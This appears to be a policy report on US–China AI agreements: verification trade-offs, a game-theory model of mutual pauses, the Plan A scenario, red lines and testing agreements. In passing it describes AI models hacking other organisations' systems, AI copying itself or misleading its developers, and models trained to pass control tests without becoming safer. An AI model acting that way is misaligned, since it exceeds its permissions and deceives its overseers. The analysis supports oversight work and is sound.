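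Compute does badly on the second feature. One cluster may serve scientists, paying customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces. A monitor checking the size of a declared training run could also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its chips, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do national-security work and how a leading laboratory organises training. Even reports containing only totals would, over time, suggest how often a laboratory runs experiments and how often its chips fail. A rival could store those reports and analyse them years later with better AI.

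### When the prize looks decisive

A government that believes frontier AI will bring lasting dominance has more to fear from inspections. If a training method might decide the contest, losing it to a spy would be a national disaster rather than a commercial loss. Chip locations also become more sensitive. Scher and colleagues see an advantage in their treaty's concentration of chips, which would make them easier to disable if a state broke the rules, but a government that feared sabotage could see the register of chip locations as a list of targets. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the maximum tolerable amount of monitoring falls.

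The minimum rises at the same time. A larger prize increases the gain from cheating, as in the example where the required chance of detection rose from 33 to 78 percent. Officials who expect one successful cheat to settle the rivalry will also tolerate less doubt. Daley describes how the two pressures reinforce each other: fear of spying leads a state to restrict access, which leaves its rival uncertain, and the rival's hardliners use that uncertainty to demand more access.

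The leader also has less reason to join. Daley's agreement is plausible only if neither country expects a small, temporary lead to become a lasting monopoly. A leader that did expect this would, by joining, show its rival when to hurry, steal or attack, and would get little useful warning in return. While the United States is ahead, this objection is stronger in Washington than in Beijing.

One result in Coe and Vaynman's model limits this argument. If monitoring revealed nothing except compliance, the two states could reach an agreement however great the temptation to cheat, even over a weapon that was decisive and quick to build. With good enough monitoring, the other side would learn of any cheating at once and be no worse off than in an open race. While the agreement held, both would save the cost of racing. A limit can therefore be verifiable even when both states believe in a decisive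 prize. In this model, that belief hinders agreement mainly by making it more dangerous for monitoring to reveal anything besides compliance.

However, the result depends on the model's assumption that a state can secure its rival's restraint by making concessions on other disputes, which fits AI poorly. If Washington expected to achieve lasting dominance, it is hard to think of a concession from Beijing that would compensate for giving it up. A government that also saw a serious risk of losing control of AI would need less compensation, because avoiding that risk would itself be worth a great deal.

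### Proving compliance without revealing secrets

Engineers may be able to reduce the trade-off by designing checks that reveal less. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a system in which a developer's computers would produce a digital fingerprint of each computation while it ran. The fingerprint identifies the data without disclosing them. Later, the developer would bring the data to a secure data centre that both countries oversaw. Computers there would check the data against the fingerprint for alterations, run the other side's tests, and release only the results.

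The system would also protect the tester, because a test of whether a model can help build biological weapons may contain dangerous knowledge, and a developer who saw the questions in advance could train the model to pass.

The non-profit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated a method that lets organisations inspect one another's code and then run it on private data without revealing the data. The method relies on confidential computing, a security feature of recent Nvidia chips. Harack thinks this is probably good enough for commercial models but would not count on it to withstand a determined effort by the United States or China. A shared data centre secure enough for state secrets would need a few years of research and engineering. Arms control offers a precedent in "zero-knowledge" checks for nuclear warheads, which *Cryptographic Data Exchange for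 Nuclear Warheads* (2025) lists among earlier work.

Such verification systems must let the inspected state confirm what monitors collected, kept and passed on, a property Daley calls "filterability". Researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work for a whole agreement against a hostile state. No filter can control what intelligence agencies infer by combining its output with satellite images, job advertisements and published research.

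The visibility of large data centres also helps, because a government can look for them with its own satellites without permission. Coe and Vaynman argue that better satellites made possible the American–Soviet missile limits of 1972, after talks on a similar freeze had failed in 1964. But satellite images reveal less about a data centre than about a missile silo, because they do not show what the chips inside are doing. Relying on each country's own intelligence might also favour Beijing, since building permits and company documents reveal a good deal about American data centres. Coe and Vaynman found that American officials saw the same imbalance with the more secretive Soviet Union.

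### Compute is not capability

Even perfect monitoring would measure only computation, which is an imperfect guide to what a model can do. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 10²⁴ in a little over four years. Negotiators could keep lowering the threshold, but monitors would then have to find smaller and smaller sites.

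Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind current language models, alone cut the required computation about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. A similar advance could make a threshold obsolete before the two governments agreed on a new one.

Developers can also improve a model without a large new training run. Reasoning models, for example, perform better with more computation on each answer, which a rule about training would not count. A cheat could spread one large run over many small data centres. Scher and Thiergart warn that collections of perhaps 5,000 chips might train a model together, so monitors might have to watch sites that look harmless on their own.

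AI progress depends on compute, algorithms and data, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026) argues that a durable halt would have to restrict all three. The draft treaty therefore bans some research as well as large training runs. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, which makes monitoring them conceivable. But monitoring would mean interviewing a rival's best scientists about their work, which would reveal more than most other kinds of inspection.

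An imperfect measure does less harm to Daley's agreement than to a cap. Large training runs are still visible and still precede many important advances, so declaring them would provide useful warning even if some advances came by other routes. But a cap meant to keep AI below a dangerous level fails if a single model exceeds that level with less computation than the rules allow.

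## How long a limit can hold before cheating pays

If a state secretly advances while an agreement is in force (a breakout), its rival has a limited time to respond before the advance becomes decisive. A warning of a secret training run is useful only if it comes within this response window. The window's length depends partly on technology and partly on what officials believe. If they think a rival would need a two-year lead to dominate their country, they can accept inspections that take a year to find a hidden project. If they think three months would be enough, they must find it within weeks, which means paying for far more monitoring.

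In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan models a mutual pause between two AI powers. Unlike the simple two-state game, the model includes the cost of monitoring and lets the time left to respond change during the pause.

### Why the window shrinks

In Gan's main example, one country is six months behind the other when the pause begins, and AI has just become able to automate machine-learning engineering. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which is what it learns from the leader. In simplified form:

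follower's speed = a + δG

Here a is the speed of the follower's own research, G is the capability gap, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. In the example, δ is 10.6 percent, and diffusion at first accounts for 81 percent of the follower's progress.

If the leader stops, diffusion fades as the gap closes, and the follower has to cover the last stretch mostly through its own research. With a constant a, it catches up after

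(1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

months. A lead of six months therefore gives the leader twelve months before the follower draws level. A follower that had kept pace entirely through its own research would need only six.

During a mutual pause, the gap stays fixed as long as both countries comply, but both keep adding compute, which doubles every six months. Quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research in this model, so a follower that starts cheating a year into the pause does research twice as fast as one that cheats on the first day. The time it needs to catch up falls from 12 months if it cheats at the start to 8.61 months if it cheats after a year and 5.74 months after two. Inspectors who need ten months to detect cheating would be fast enough at the start but too slow a year later, even though the visible lead had not changed.

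The starting figures are judgments by a group of AI forecasters. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts the American lead at about four to eight months and estimates that China would need roughly a year to catch up if the United States halted. The 81 percent share for diffusion comes from fitting the model to such figures, and nobody has measured it directly.

### Two conditions for cooperation

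Without monitoring, the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Gan assigns the same illustrative payoffs to both:

- a mutual pause (C) is worth 2.5;
- a breakout that the rival does not answer (B) is worth 3.2;
- an open race (R) is worth 1.0;
- waiting while the rival advances is worth 0.6.

If monitors catch a breakout in time, the other country restarts its own programme, because that gives it a payoff of 1.0 instead of 0.6. The cheating country then gets 1.0 instead of 3.2.

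The first condition is that monitoring must be good enough to deter a breakout. If m is the number of findings per month that monitors would make on average while a country was cheating, and w is the response window in months, then

m ≥ ln[(B − R)/(C − R)] / w

With these payoffs the logarithm is 0.383, so a twelve-month window requires 0.032 findings per month.

The second condition is that monitoring must cost no more than either country gains by cooperating. If each unit of monitoring costs each country k, then

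m ≤ (C − R)/k

The example sets k at 27, so neither country will pay for more than 0.056 findings per month. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 6.89 months, which the paper calls the critical window. The follower's catch-up time falls below that after 18.9 months.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Findings per month needed to deter | Payoff from cooperating, after monitoring costs |
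|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Monitors could still deter cheating at month 24, but cooperation would then be worth less to each country than the 1.0 it could get from an open race, so neither would pay for the monitoring.

Deterrence here means only that cheating is no better than complying on average. At the minimum level of monitoring, a breakout still succeeds 68 percent of the time, but the 32 percent chance of ending up in an open race lowers the expected value of cheating to 2.5, the same as complying. A government that expected one successful breakout to end its independence would hardly be reassured. Cutting the chance of success to 10 percent at the start of the pause would take 0.19 findings per month, more than three times what either country would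 accept. The most monitoring they would accept gives roughly an even chance of catching a cheat in time.

### What moves the date

| Change to the main example | Last month at which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never begins |
| Both countries do matched safety research | 25.5 |
| Restarting takes two months after a finding | 10.9 |
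| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |

Cheaper monitoring has the largest effect. In the example, the pause lasts 36 months, and a side that started cheating after month 31.8 would not have time to catch up before the leader's scheduled restart. Halving the cost of monitoring would therefore protect almost the whole pause.

Under matched safety research, the follower does as much safety work as the leader, and inspectors verify it. In the simulations, this cuts the risk of catastrophe during a three-year mutual pause by about a third. In the game, that lower risk raises the value of cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6, which makes a breakout less tempting and monitoring more worthwhile. The critical window falls to 5.44 months.

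Supporters of an American lead can also cite the model, in which measures that protect the lead give a pause more time. Halving diffusion, for instance through better security at the laboratories, would lengthen the initial catch-up time to nearly 15 months. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter, as chip controls might, would lengthen it to 13.5 months.

However, a lead can also weaken the follower's interest in the agreement. The main example assumes that an open race would leave each country with half of the strategic control at stake. If the leader expected 55 percent, the follower would gain less by cooperating, and the agreement would last only until month 10.8. At 60 percent, it would fail before month 3. Gan treats the two effects separately, so the model does not show whether a larger lead helps on balance.

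An agreement that lasts only a year or two could still be valuable. In the simulations, the risk of catastrophe is 80 percent in a race, 27 percent with a 12-month mutual pause and 7 percent with a 24-month pause. Those figures assume the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other country's AI. Without that assumption, a 24-month pause leaves the risk at 79 percent.

### The size of the prize

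A larger prize shortens the agreement only up to a point, so its effect is less simple than the race argument suggests. By the paper's formulas, doubling the value that both governments place on strategic control raises the critical window to 8.9 months and ends cooperation at about month 11. As the value rises further, the agreement lasts longer, because catastrophe would destroy the larger prize too and governments would give up more to avoid a race. At five times the original value, the agreement would last about as long as it did before the increase.

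That reversal holds only if the cost of monitoring stays the same as the stakes rise. Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses and leaves out the transparency–security trade-off. If exposed secrets added about 75 percent to the cost, no agreement could begin. If the prize and the cost of monitoring both doubled, the critical window would be almost 18 months, far longer than the follower's catch-up time. The published dates are therefore too optimistic for governments that believe in a decisive prize.

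The model also assumes that a breakout succeeds once the follower passes the paused leader. In Gan's simulation, the follower does pass the leader if it cheats from the first day and the leader waits out the full three years. But the leader then restarts with far more compute and is still the first to build AI that surpasses top human experts in every field, in month 39.6. The breakout is therefore not decisive if what matters is reaching that milestone first. The deadline applies to governments that fear even a temporary lead, for example because the rival could use it for a military attack.

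Extreme fear of catastrophe can also undermine a pause. If governments believed that a race carried the 80 percent risk of catastrophe used in the simulations, a country that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than race too, so its threat to restart would not be credible. Safety research during the pause would make a race less dangerous, and after about six months the threat would become credible. At the baseline cost of monitoring, cooperation would then hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

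### Rivals who are nearly equal

The twelve-month window exists because the follower depends heavily on the leader. A follower that was six months behind, had the same compute as the leader and learned nothing from it would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, more than either country would pay for. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement could begin, but by the paper's formulas it would last only about five months. China is far from this case because it has much less compute than the United States.

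If the two countries were level, whichever one cheated would immediately be ahead. If any lead were decisive, no amount of monitoring would help. But the two could still reach an agreement if only a large lead were decisive. Leads are measured here in months of full-speed progress.

| Lead that would be decisive | Last month at which equals can cooperate |
|---|---|
| 6 months | Never begins |
| 9 months | 5.7 |
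| 12 months | 12.4 |
| 18 months | 22.8 |

Whether two equal powers can keep a pause could therefore depend entirely on how large a lead they believe would settle the contest. With the same technology and inspectors, governments that thought a six-month lead was enough could not begin a pause, while governments that thought it would take an 18-month lead could cooperate for almost two years.

### A five-year pause

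The most detailed proposal for a long pause is Plan A, which AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* calls "a recommendation, not a prediction". In this scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities, pause in 2035 at the level of top human experts and restart in 2040. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo described the plan's principles as buying time, publishing all frontier research, spreading AI widely and making progress reversible. AI Futures Project puts the chance of something like it happening at 5 to 20 percent.

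Sixty months is far longer than the 18.9 months in the main example. A rough extension of Gan's equations suggests that a pause would hold for about three years if monitoring cost half the baseline price, and for the full five only if it cost around a sixth. The comparison is loose, since Plan A pauses at a much higher level of capability than the model does. Publishing research would also narrow the gap between the two countries, so the less favourable results for equals may be the better guide.

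Plan A relies mainly on preventing a country that cheats from using most of its chips. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the scenario, the two governments could track 98.5 percent of existing chips and move them to data centres that both sides audit. In the scenario's calculations, the hidden remainder would need more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage. Another defence of the plan, *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, estimates that a secret project would have about a thirtieth of the compute that the leading laboratories had before the deal.

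Denying a secret project new chips changes the result considerably, because in the model the follower's research capacity keeps growing. By the same equations, a secret project with a thirtieth of a leading programme's compute and no new chips would need about eight years to match the progress a full-speed programme makes in its first year. If the secret project's compute doubled every six months, it would need less than three years. A five-year pause is therefore much more plausible if inspectors can keep new chips out of hidden sites.

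How many chips a state could hide at the start is uncertain. *Additional research for Plan A* reports that team members had different intuitions about covert projects. A reader there quotes the scenario's estimate that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The public chip count discussed earlier left at most about 5 percent unaccounted for.

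A country could also openly break the deal by seizing the data centres it had declared. Inspectors would notice at once, but their warning might come too late. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calculates that compute in the scenario grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If the deal collapsed in 2040, an intelligence explosion that would originally have taken a year might take a day.

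Plan A would let each country destroy the data centres that its rival has built since the deal. Each might hold remote kill switches for the other's new data centres, or build its own where the other could destroy them without starting a war. Kokotajlo suggests Mongolia for American sites and Canada for Chinese ones. If this worked, both countries would return to roughly the compute they had when they signed, and would regain most of the lost response time. But by the late 2030s in the scenario, AI does most of the work in the economy, so each government would have to give its main rival the power to shut much of that economy down. It is hard to imagine leaders who regard AI as the key to dominance agreeing to that.

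Limiting the growth of compute would be a more direct solution. Forethought's figures imply that compute doubles about once a year between 2033 and 2040, half as fast as in Gan's example. At that rate, the agreement in the main example would last a little over three years, or more than five if monitoring were half the price. A commenter who worked on the scenario thinks that heavy restrictions on the supply of compute could gain 15 to 30 years on their own. *Additional research for Plan A* says that limits on compute are easier to enforce than limits on algorithms.

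The scenario allows compute to grow because chips in a monitored building cannot leak to a hidden project the way better algorithms can. Growth in compute also provides the economic benefits that would make a pause attractive to both governments. A freeze on new chips would give up much of that benefit. It would also preserve the American advantage in compute, so Beijing would have good reason to reject it.

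## Shared red lines and testing agreements

A cap on compute would slow AI development in both countries and require inspections of their data centres. Some testing agreements and some red lines, which prohibit particular acts or capabilities, would require almost no concessions from either country, but others would be as hard to accept as a cap.

### What a red line forbids

Red lines can ban a use, a capability or a behaviour. A ban on a use restricts what people do with AI. For example, a government might promise never to let AI launch nuclear weapons, however capable the AI is. A ban on a capability restricts what developers may build. It might rule out any model able to help a novice design a pathogen, even if nobody has ever asked it to. A ban on a behaviour concerns what an AI system does without instructions, such as copying itself onto another computer.

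The best-known proposals come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between senior Chinese and Western scientists that began in 2023. At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on five red lines, set out in the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The signatories included Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. According to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*, the head of Zhipu and the head of research at ByteDance also signed, though their signatures did not bind their companies.

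The table begins with the nuclear example and then lists the scientists' five lines.

| Red line | Type | Could the other country see a breach? | Would keeping it cost any lead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides whether to use nuclear weapons | Use | Probably not before a launch | No |
| AI substantially helps people design weapons of mass destruction | Capability | Yes, in models it can test | Little, if safeguards can block this help alone |
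| AI can carry out very damaging cyberattacks by itself | Capability | Yes, in models it can test; real attacks are hard to trace | A lot, since the same skills have commercial and military uses |
| AI copies or improves itself without human approval and help | Behaviour | Rarely, since the evidence is in the developer's records | Little while people approve each step, but potentially a lot if approval slows automated research |
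| AI acts to gain undue power | Behaviour | Only if it causes a visible incident | Little |
| AI consistently misleads developers or regulators about the other dangers | Behaviour | Hardly ever, since such a model might also pass the tests | Little, apart from the time that safety work takes |

Under the 2024 statement, no AI system should be *able* to copy itself without approval or to consistently mislead its developers. This is much stricter than forbidding those acts. An AI agent that can rent a server and install software already has many of the skills it would need to copy itself, so a literal ban on the ability could rule out useful products. Banning only the act of self-copying would allow the agent but require its developer to keep it under control.

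Developers may already have crossed the red line on cyberattacks. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that models they were using internally had hacked other organisations' systems, according to the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Whether this crossed the red line depends on how much damage counts as "serious", which the scientists did not define.

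Later meetings relied less on outright bans. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), signed in Venice, proposed early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model might be close to a red line. A developer whose model passed a threshold would have to present strong evidence that it was safe, because tests alone give only a rough understanding of it. The London meeting of April 2026 focused on AI-driven attacks by criminals and terrorists. Its statement, published in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), recommended legally binding thresholds for hacking ability that would trigger tests and, where necessary, a delayed release. Trusted defenders would get early access to a dangerous model so that they could fix weaknesses before others exploited them.

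The London scientists therefore wanted to manage an ability that the 2024 statement would have forbidden. They did not withdraw the earlier red lines, but by then some frontier models could do hacking work in hours that had taken specialists weeks. A ban on a capability is harder to negotiate once the capability exists, because whoever has it would have to give it up.

The United States is in a better position than China to check whether the other is complying with a capability ban. American testers can download China's open-weight models, as CAISI has done with DeepSeek's, while the developers of the leading American models keep their weights private. But American testers usually have to wait until a Chinese developer has released its model, and by then nobody can recall it.

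Race framing is most damaging to bans on capabilities that would help a country win. A ban on AI that hacks or improves itself is close to a cap on frontier AI development, and a government that expects a decisive advantage from winning will resist it for the same reasons. Race framing is less of an obstacle to bans on deception and power-seeking, because no government gains from AI that misleads its own developers. The main difficulty with these bans is technical. Sheehan (2026) observes in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that even the world's leading AI scientists do not know how to keep the technology safe as it grows more powerful. Both governments could therefore sincerely promise to prevent such behaviour and still fail to do so.

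### Two pledges on human control

The two countries' leaders have publicly endorsed bans only on uses of AI. On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that China's official summary echoed the point.

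Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said it was the first time the two countries had made this statement. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), he described the statement as a place to start. He was mainly concerned about the long-term risk if two nuclear powers could agree on almost nothing about AI or nuclear weapons, and he did not claim that either government was about to hand its nuclear weapons to AI. He distinguished the statement from arms control, by which he meant rules about how many weapons a country has and where it deploys them. Under Schelling and Halperin's wider definition, the statement would count as arms control.

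The pledge demands little because it affirms a need rather than promising an action, and it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. AI could still interpret the radar data, conclude that an attack was under way and recommend a response, leaving a president a few minutes to approve it. The president would make the decision but might have no practical way to question the AI's advice.

Neither country can check the other's compliance. An inspector would need access to the software that controls nuclear forces, which is among a state's most closely guarded secrets, and might learn how to disable it. The inspected country could also change the software after the inspector left.

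This matters less if each government would keep the pledge anyway, as MacCarthy and Schonander believe. But the reasons for keeping it could weaken. If Beijing believed that American AI would soon threaten its nuclear deterrent, it might want weapons that could retaliate automatically, like the Soviet "dead hand". Belief in a decisive prize did not prevent the pledge, but it could make the pledge harder to keep in a crisis.

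When a reporter asked whether Trump would carry out the agreement, Sullivan said the outgoing administration had received no assurances. The idea nevertheless survived the change of president. The Shenzhen understanding of November 2026 is broader, covering military action in general.

Bessent described the limit on military AI in several ways in one television interview quoted by AsiaOne. He first said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that super intelligence makes, then that it should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and later that no major operation should be launched without a person involved. The first version would apply even to an AI-controlled gun that shoots down incoming missiles, while the last might allow AI to choose every target once a commander had started the operation.

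The Shenzhen understanding covers more than the nuclear pledge but, as Bessent worded it, requires less human authority. A commander who approves a thousand targets chosen by a machine is "involved" but may not meaningfully control the outcome. Bessent also did not say what makes an operation major. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

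Compliance, again, cannot be observed from outside. A country can see that a missile has struck, but not whether an officer or a program selected the target. The attacker could produce records afterwards, but it could falsify them, and genuine records would reveal how its forces choose targets.

A strict version would also put a military that followed it at a greater disadvantage than the nuclear pledge does. In drone combat or missile defence, forces that waited for human approval might lose to faster forces that did not. Each side would therefore have good reason to fear that the other was cheating. The present wording is vague enough to avoid this problem, because either government can classify an awkward case as minor.

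The Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips in the same week as the Shenzhen meeting. The two governments can evidently endorse a red line on military use while competing hard over compute. Their agreement is weak evidence that they would accept stricter red lines, because neither government has had to give up anything outsiders can identify.

### A ladder of testing agreements

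Testing agreements range from exchanging methods to testing each other's models. In between, governments could share results or run the same tests separately. Each further step gives a country better information about its rival and exposes more of its own work.

Exchanging testing methods is the step the two governments have come closest to taking. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that a new dialogue would include sharing these methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). MacCarthy and Schonander suggest starting with three dangers: hacking, help with weapons of mass destruction, and errors that could cause disasters in critical infrastructure. Experts would compare how they look for these dangers before a model's release, including through red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

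Another proposal concerns loss of control. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe a visit to Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026, where they presented a list of warning signs for detecting a loss of control before it becomes a crisis. The list was developed at the Institute for Security and Technology and uses intelligence agencies' methods. They found enough interest to support a structured dialogue, and argue that common cause on shared risks "is not a concession". Their evidence comes from conferences and private conversations, so it shows that Chinese experts are willing to discuss the subject but not what Beijing would accept.

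Exchanging testing methods can leak dangerous knowledge. Sheehan warns that there is sometimes "a fine line" between working out how to test for an ability and working out how to build it. A developer can use automatically scored hacking exercises to train a model as well as test it, by rewarding the model each time it succeeds. Testers also have to discover which tools and instructions bring out a model's full abilities, and an attacker could use the same techniques.

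The danger of sharing test methods depends on what they test. Methods for detecting whether a model evades human control offer a rival little military benefit, although a developer could use them to train a model to pass the test without making it safer. Methods for measuring hacking ability are much more sensitive. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that the United States has classified its main test of this kind, partly because the thresholds could reveal how American agencies attack and defend networks. The London scientists considered cyberattacks the most urgent danger, so the methods the two countries need soonest may be the hardest for them to exchange.

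Sheehan's rule is to share techniques that improve safety much more than capability. If a technique made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, the United States would probably want even its adversaries to use it. Where the details are too risky to share, experts could discuss their general approach instead.

The earlier worked game shows how belief in a decisive prize affects this judgement. Suppose two equal states are racing, with a 15 percent risk of a catastrophe that counts as a loss of 1. One state can share a method that cuts the risk by a quarter but also helps its rival to compete. If the winner takes everything, sharing is worthwhile as long as it lowers the sharer's chance of winning by less than about 6 percentage points. If the winner's advantage is only 0.4, the limit rises to 19 points. A state that thinks the prize is decisive will therefore accept only about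 a third as large a drop in its chance of winning. Greater fear of catastrophe also raises the limit. If catastrophe counts as a loss of 4, the limit is 19 points even when the winner takes everything.

Nobody can reliably estimate how much a small gain in capability changes the odds of winning, so officials who distrust China can always assume that the leak would be too large. But the example also shows that a country can believe the winner gets a decisive prize and still benefit from helping its rival with safety.

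Sharing test results, rather than just methods, might reveal how capable an unreleased model is or which tricks defeat its safeguards. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, information about capabilities could make a race more dangerous. Good results are also hard to believe, since a government can leave out the bad ones.

Reports of failures are more credible because a government has little reason to invent an embarrassing one. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, proposed that American officials brief their Chinese counterparts on one of the July hacking incidents, which involved OpenAI and a victim, the AI company Hugging Face. The think tank quotes former OpenAI board member Helen Toner, who argues that honestly showing China what Americans are observing would be a powerful way to influence it.

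The think tank also wanted both countries to publish their latest research on aligning and controlling AI models, arguing that better techniques give no country a long-term advantage. That is doubtful, because businesses and armed forces can delegate more work to AI that reliably does what they want. The think tank had a stronger argument for the United States to publish even if China does not. If Chinese developers built the techniques into open-weight models, all users of those models, including Americans, would benefit.

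**Running the same tests separately.** If each government ran an agreed set of tests on its own country's models, neither would have to give the other access to them. The results would be comparable only if both testers tried equally hard. A tester who gave a model poor tools or too little time could keep its score below a threshold without falsifying anything. The countries would also have to choose between sharing the test questions, which could then end up in training data, and keeping them secret, which would require a trusted custodian. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists secure infrastructure for evaluations as a research topic.

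In late summer 2026, China's state broadcaster called for distinguishing a "genuine security threat" from mere technological competition, according to the Center for American Progress. That distinction is a possible starting point for an agreement, and a common test could help draw it by setting the level of capability that both governments would treat as a threat. The broadcaster also wanted the United States to prove first that any rules were equally effective against American companies. The think tank also mentions a Chinese proposal for "joint testing and possible regulation" of seriously harmful capabilities, and recommends a working group to find out what Beijing means by it.

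**Testing each other's models** directly would provide the best evidence but carry the greatest risk. A tester who can send a model enough questions can use the answers for distillation, and one who has the weights can copy the model. If the model is dangerous because it hacks well, access also gives the tester a weapon. A secure, jointly controlled data centre, like the one Harack proposes, could reduce these risks but would take years to build.

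Access to AI models has already caused friction. In 2026 Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Claude Mythos. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep model access off the agenda, and quote Paul Triolo's view that it is "politically radioactive" in the United States. Chinese researchers argue that they cannot assess a model's safety without access to it, but the Asia Society notes that this can sound to Washington like an attempt to obtain American technology.

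Race framing most affects the agreements that require the deepest cooperation. An American official can defend discussing testing methods with China as a way to make Chinese models safer for everyone. But giving Chinese testers access to the best American model would be almost impossible to defend to anyone who believes its secrets could decide the race.

### Who would do the testing

Even governments that wanted to cooperate would struggle to decide which agencies should do it. The Asia Society argues that neither country has one institution that can test frontier models, decide what to do about the results and negotiate with a foreign power. It calls this the "expertise-authority gap" because the people who know most about the models usually lack power, and the powerful agencies lack expertise.

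In the United States, CAISI has the most experience testing frontier models, but its arrangements with companies are voluntary and it cannot stop a release. It is also politically vulnerable. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new head, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. In June officials reportedly told it to stop publishing evaluations while the government implemented a new executive order, although its assessment of Kimi K3 with Britain's testers appeared later.

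The June order adds a classified process for testing models' hacking ability. Developers can choose to give the government up to 30 days' access before release. Security agencies lead this process with CAISI's help, and the White House's cyber office has tried to take charge of frontier AI policy. The Department of Energy and its nuclear security agency have separate expertise from testing Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024. The Treasury, which leads the talks with China, has only a small staff working on AI.

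China has stronger powers over its companies but no clear counterpart to CAISI. Sheehan describes a system of compulsory registration and testing that Chinese regulators first developed to control online information and have since extended to other risks. The Cyberspace Administration runs the registration system, while other ministries handle industry, research, policing and foreign affairs. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network of institutions that does not test models itself, though some of its members do. One of the stronger candidates for a counterpart, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on an American trade blacklist, which would make cooperation awkward.

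The two countries have some common ground for technical talks. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee updated in September 2025, grades risks by severity and covers loss of control and the misuse of AI for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The Asia Society thinks these weapons may be the easiest subject to start with, because neither government wants knowledge about them to spread to third parties.

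Even modest talks can be derailed when governments send the wrong people. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the United States sent technical experts to a meeting in Geneva in May 2024, while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the talks drifted into trade disputes. The Asia Society attributes that channel's failure to generalist diplomats and security officials on both sides. Both accounts imply that delegations need people who understand the tests as well as people who can make decisions.

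This obstacle is partly independent of race framing. Even if Trump stopped talking about a race, he would still have to choose an agency to run joint tests, and Xi would have to find it a counterpart. The Asia Society expects the process to take at least one to two years. But race framing helps explain why the institutions are weak. When American policymakers see regulation mainly as a handicap against China, even a voluntary review can look like the first step towards licensing, which makes it harder to give any agency real authority.

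### Safety measures in parallel

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, proposes "AI safety in parallel", which does not require a bargain. Each country would test and regulate its own AI for its own national security, whatever the other did. The two governments would still talk, so that each could learn from the other's methods and know roughly what precautions the other was taking. Sheehan regards binding agreements as a possible bonus.

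This approach avoids several problems that make agreements difficult. Neither country has to trust the other's promises, and a president can defend domestic safety rules without presenting them as a concession to Beijing. Sheehan also rules out trading Chinese safety measures for looser American chip controls. He argues that a country that adopted such measures only to win a concession would not make the sustained effort they require.

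Regular conversations could also correct exaggerated fears. Governments that know nothing about each other's precautions tend to assume there are none. Sheehan thinks experts can often tell in discussion whether their counterparts have thought seriously about a danger, even if they cannot verify a claim about a particular test. In a trust game, such evidence might make a government more willing to hold back. But it mainly shows that the other side understands the danger, not that it has decided against racing.

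Each government would also take only the precautions it considered worthwhile for itself, without having to consider all the harm an accident could do to the other country. Parallel measures would therefore tend to produce less safety than the two countries would choose together. They also depend on each government wanting to act. Xi called in July 2026 for measures to "forestall loss of control", according to MIRI's collection of Chinese statements, *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), but Trump has been reluctant to add guardrails.

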